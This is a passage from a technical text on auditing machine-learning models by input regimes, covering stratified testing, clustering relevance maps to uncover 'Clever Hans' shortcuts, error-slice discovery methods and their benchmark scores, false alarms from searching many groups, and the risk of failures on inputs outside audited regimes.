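Dividing tests between regimes (stratifying them) makes an estimate more precise only if inputs within a regime tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose regime $k$ contains a share $W_k$ of the inputs and has failure rate $p_k$, and the overall failure rate is $p$. If the auditor divides $n$ tests between the regimes in proportion to their size, the variance of the estimated overall failure rate falls by

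$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_k W_k\,(p_k - p)^2$$

compared with completely random tests. If every regime has the same failure rate, this is zero and the division gains nothing.

For example, suppose a network fails on 5% of inputs. If one regime contains all the failures and nothing else, a single test in each regime reveals the problem. If the failures are spread evenly through a regime that holds half of the inputs, that regime's failure rate is 10%, and testing by regime reduces the variance of the estimated overall failure rate by only about 5%.

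A good local model doesn't guarantee that the network's failures are uniform across a regime, because the network can follow the same linear function throughout while the true answers vary. A large sample can also miss a rare exception, such as a narrow bump in the output. A proven limit on the gap between the network and the local model rules out large bumps, but we still have to compare the network's predictions with the right answers to know whether they are correct.

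### Finding a bad strategy by clustering explanations

Auditors have sometimes found faulty regimes without using linear models. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined image classifiers with layer-wise relevance propagation. This technique divides a classifier's score among an image's pixels to map what contributed to the decision. They then clustered the maps to find groups of images with similar explanations.

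The best-known result concerns a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that is not a neural network. The clustering revealed four strategies for recognising horses. One relied on the horse and rider, and another on hurdles and other surroundings. The other two relied on a source tag, a copyright notice in the corner of the picture, one in upright images and the other in wide images. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

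Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed this by editing pictures. Removing the tag made the classifier fail to recognise a horse, and adding one to a picture of a car changed the answer from "car" to "horse". The classifier had performed well on the standard test images because many of them had the same tags.

The method also revealed that a neural network trained on the same pictures recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the edges. The researchers had added this padding to make the pictures square, and they had missed its effect when they inspected the maps by hand. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

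These groups are useful because an auditor can describe them and test the description by changing the picture. But clustering only suggests where to look. A cluster of similar maps doesn't show that one simple model reproduces the classifier's scores, and the auditor still has to recognise that a source tag is a bad reason to classify a picture as a horse.

### Searching for groups with many errors

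Other methods search directly for error slices, which are groups of similar inputs on which a model often fails. Researchers can test these methods on models whose error slices are already known. To compute a common score, precision@10, they match each known slice with the most similar slice the method found, then count how many of the found slice's ten most typical members belong to the known slice.

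*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) introduced MCSD, a method that looks for high-error inputs that lie close together. The paper compared MCSD with three earlier methods on 886 test settings, each with a trained image classifier. The table shows precision@10 as a percentage for three causes of error.

| Method | Misleading correlation | Rare kind of image | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
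| MCSD | 47 | 61 | 61 |
| Domino | 36 | 53 | 52 |
| Spotlight | 32 | 29 | 43 |
| PlaneSpot | 26 | 18 | 29 |

Even with the best method, around half of the ten most typical images were often from outside the true group.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on four datasets, each with two known faulty groups. On ordinary networks, the best score for each dataset was between 53% and 75%. The paper's own method scored between 78% and 100%, but it works only on concept bottleneck models, which first predict features that people have named, such as a bird's size, and then use only those features to choose an answer. Training these models usually requires someone to label the features, and the method may miss a fault that the chosen features don't describe.

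These scores can make a method look more useful than it is. On a dataset of birds, Domino scored 53% for an ordinary network, but only 5% of all the images in its matching groups belonged to the true groups. The scoring also relies on knowledge of the true groups to choose which found group to count, and an auditor doesn't have that knowledge. Suppose a true group makes up 10% of the images and a method divides the images randomly into 20 groups. The best match will contain about three true members among its top ten, so the random grouping will score about 30%.

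It is harder still to measure how many faulty groups a method misses. *GH-ESD* (2025) points out that the groups a method finds can split or merge the true ones, so the count of missed groups depends on how one matches the two sets. In ordinary use there is no list of true groups to match against. *HiBug2* (2025) adds that separate groups aren't necessarily separate faults, since correcting one also improved results on others that overlapped with it.

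Searching through many groups also produces false alarms. With 20 yes-or-no properties, one can define 9,920 groups using up to three conditions. If a model makes errors on 30% of inputs regardless of these properties, and each group has ten examples, about 16 groups will have an error rate of at least 80% by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) gives an example of a group of long-document questions, defined by three conditions, with a 93% error rate. It treats such search results as unconfirmed candidates. An auditor can confirm one by measuring the error rate on new inputs that meet the same conditions.

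People can help define which groups of errors matter. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) studied errors in detecting toxic comments. Their method chose which errors to show an annotator, who said whether each belonged to a particular group. For several groups, it achieved competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the available labels. This saves work once someone has recognised a pattern, but some patterns may still go unnoticed.

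### Inputs that fit no regime

The main objection to auditing by regimes is that the network may fail on inputs outside them. If the regimes cover 99% of inputs and the failure rate within them is below 0.1%, the overall failure rate could still be about 1.1%, because the network might fail on every uncovered input. The uncovered share can also grow when a bank enters a new market or a hospital buys a new scanner. Xu and colleagues warn that regions far from the training data are often considered unreliable.

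The auditor can reply that the system should send any input that fits no regime to a person. The membership rule alone may not identify these inputs. A gate that picks the regime with the highest score assigns every input to some regime, and if the scores are linear, a very extreme input can look like an especially clear member. The system therefore needs a separate check, such as a limit on how far an input may lie from those the auditor tested. New activation patterns are not a useful warning in large networks, because almost every ordinary input produces one.

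A stronger check is to run the network and the local model side by side and flag any input on which their outputs differ by more than the tolerance. This would catch a hidden bump whenever an input landed on it, even if earlier tests had missed it. The check takes little compute, but it may leave many cases for people to review. With a million loan applications a year, 99% coverage would leave 10,000. A single linear model covered about 60% of cases on census data, and that coverage would leave 400,000.

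The side-by-side check fails when the network and the local model make the same mistake. In Xu and colleagues' MNIST experiment with 5% changes, many altered images that fooled the network lay in the same linear regions as the originals. The exact local model for such a region gives the same wrong answer as the network, and the altered image still looks like an ordinary digit, so neither check would flag the error. Similarly, a picture of a car with a source tag would fit the Fisher vector classifier's "source tag" strategy perfectly.

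Changes in the data can cause the same problem. In Eshbaugh's house-price experiment, the network's error rose sharply in the richest districts, but its agreement with the linear surrogate did not fall. Monitoring that agreement would therefore have missed the rise in error, though it would have raised an alarm in the poorest districts.

Flagging therefore protects against behaviour the audit didn't describe, but not against described behaviour that is wrong for the new inputs. To find such errors, the auditor has to read the local models critically and keep comparing the network's predictions with actual outcomes, which for a loan may take years to appear.
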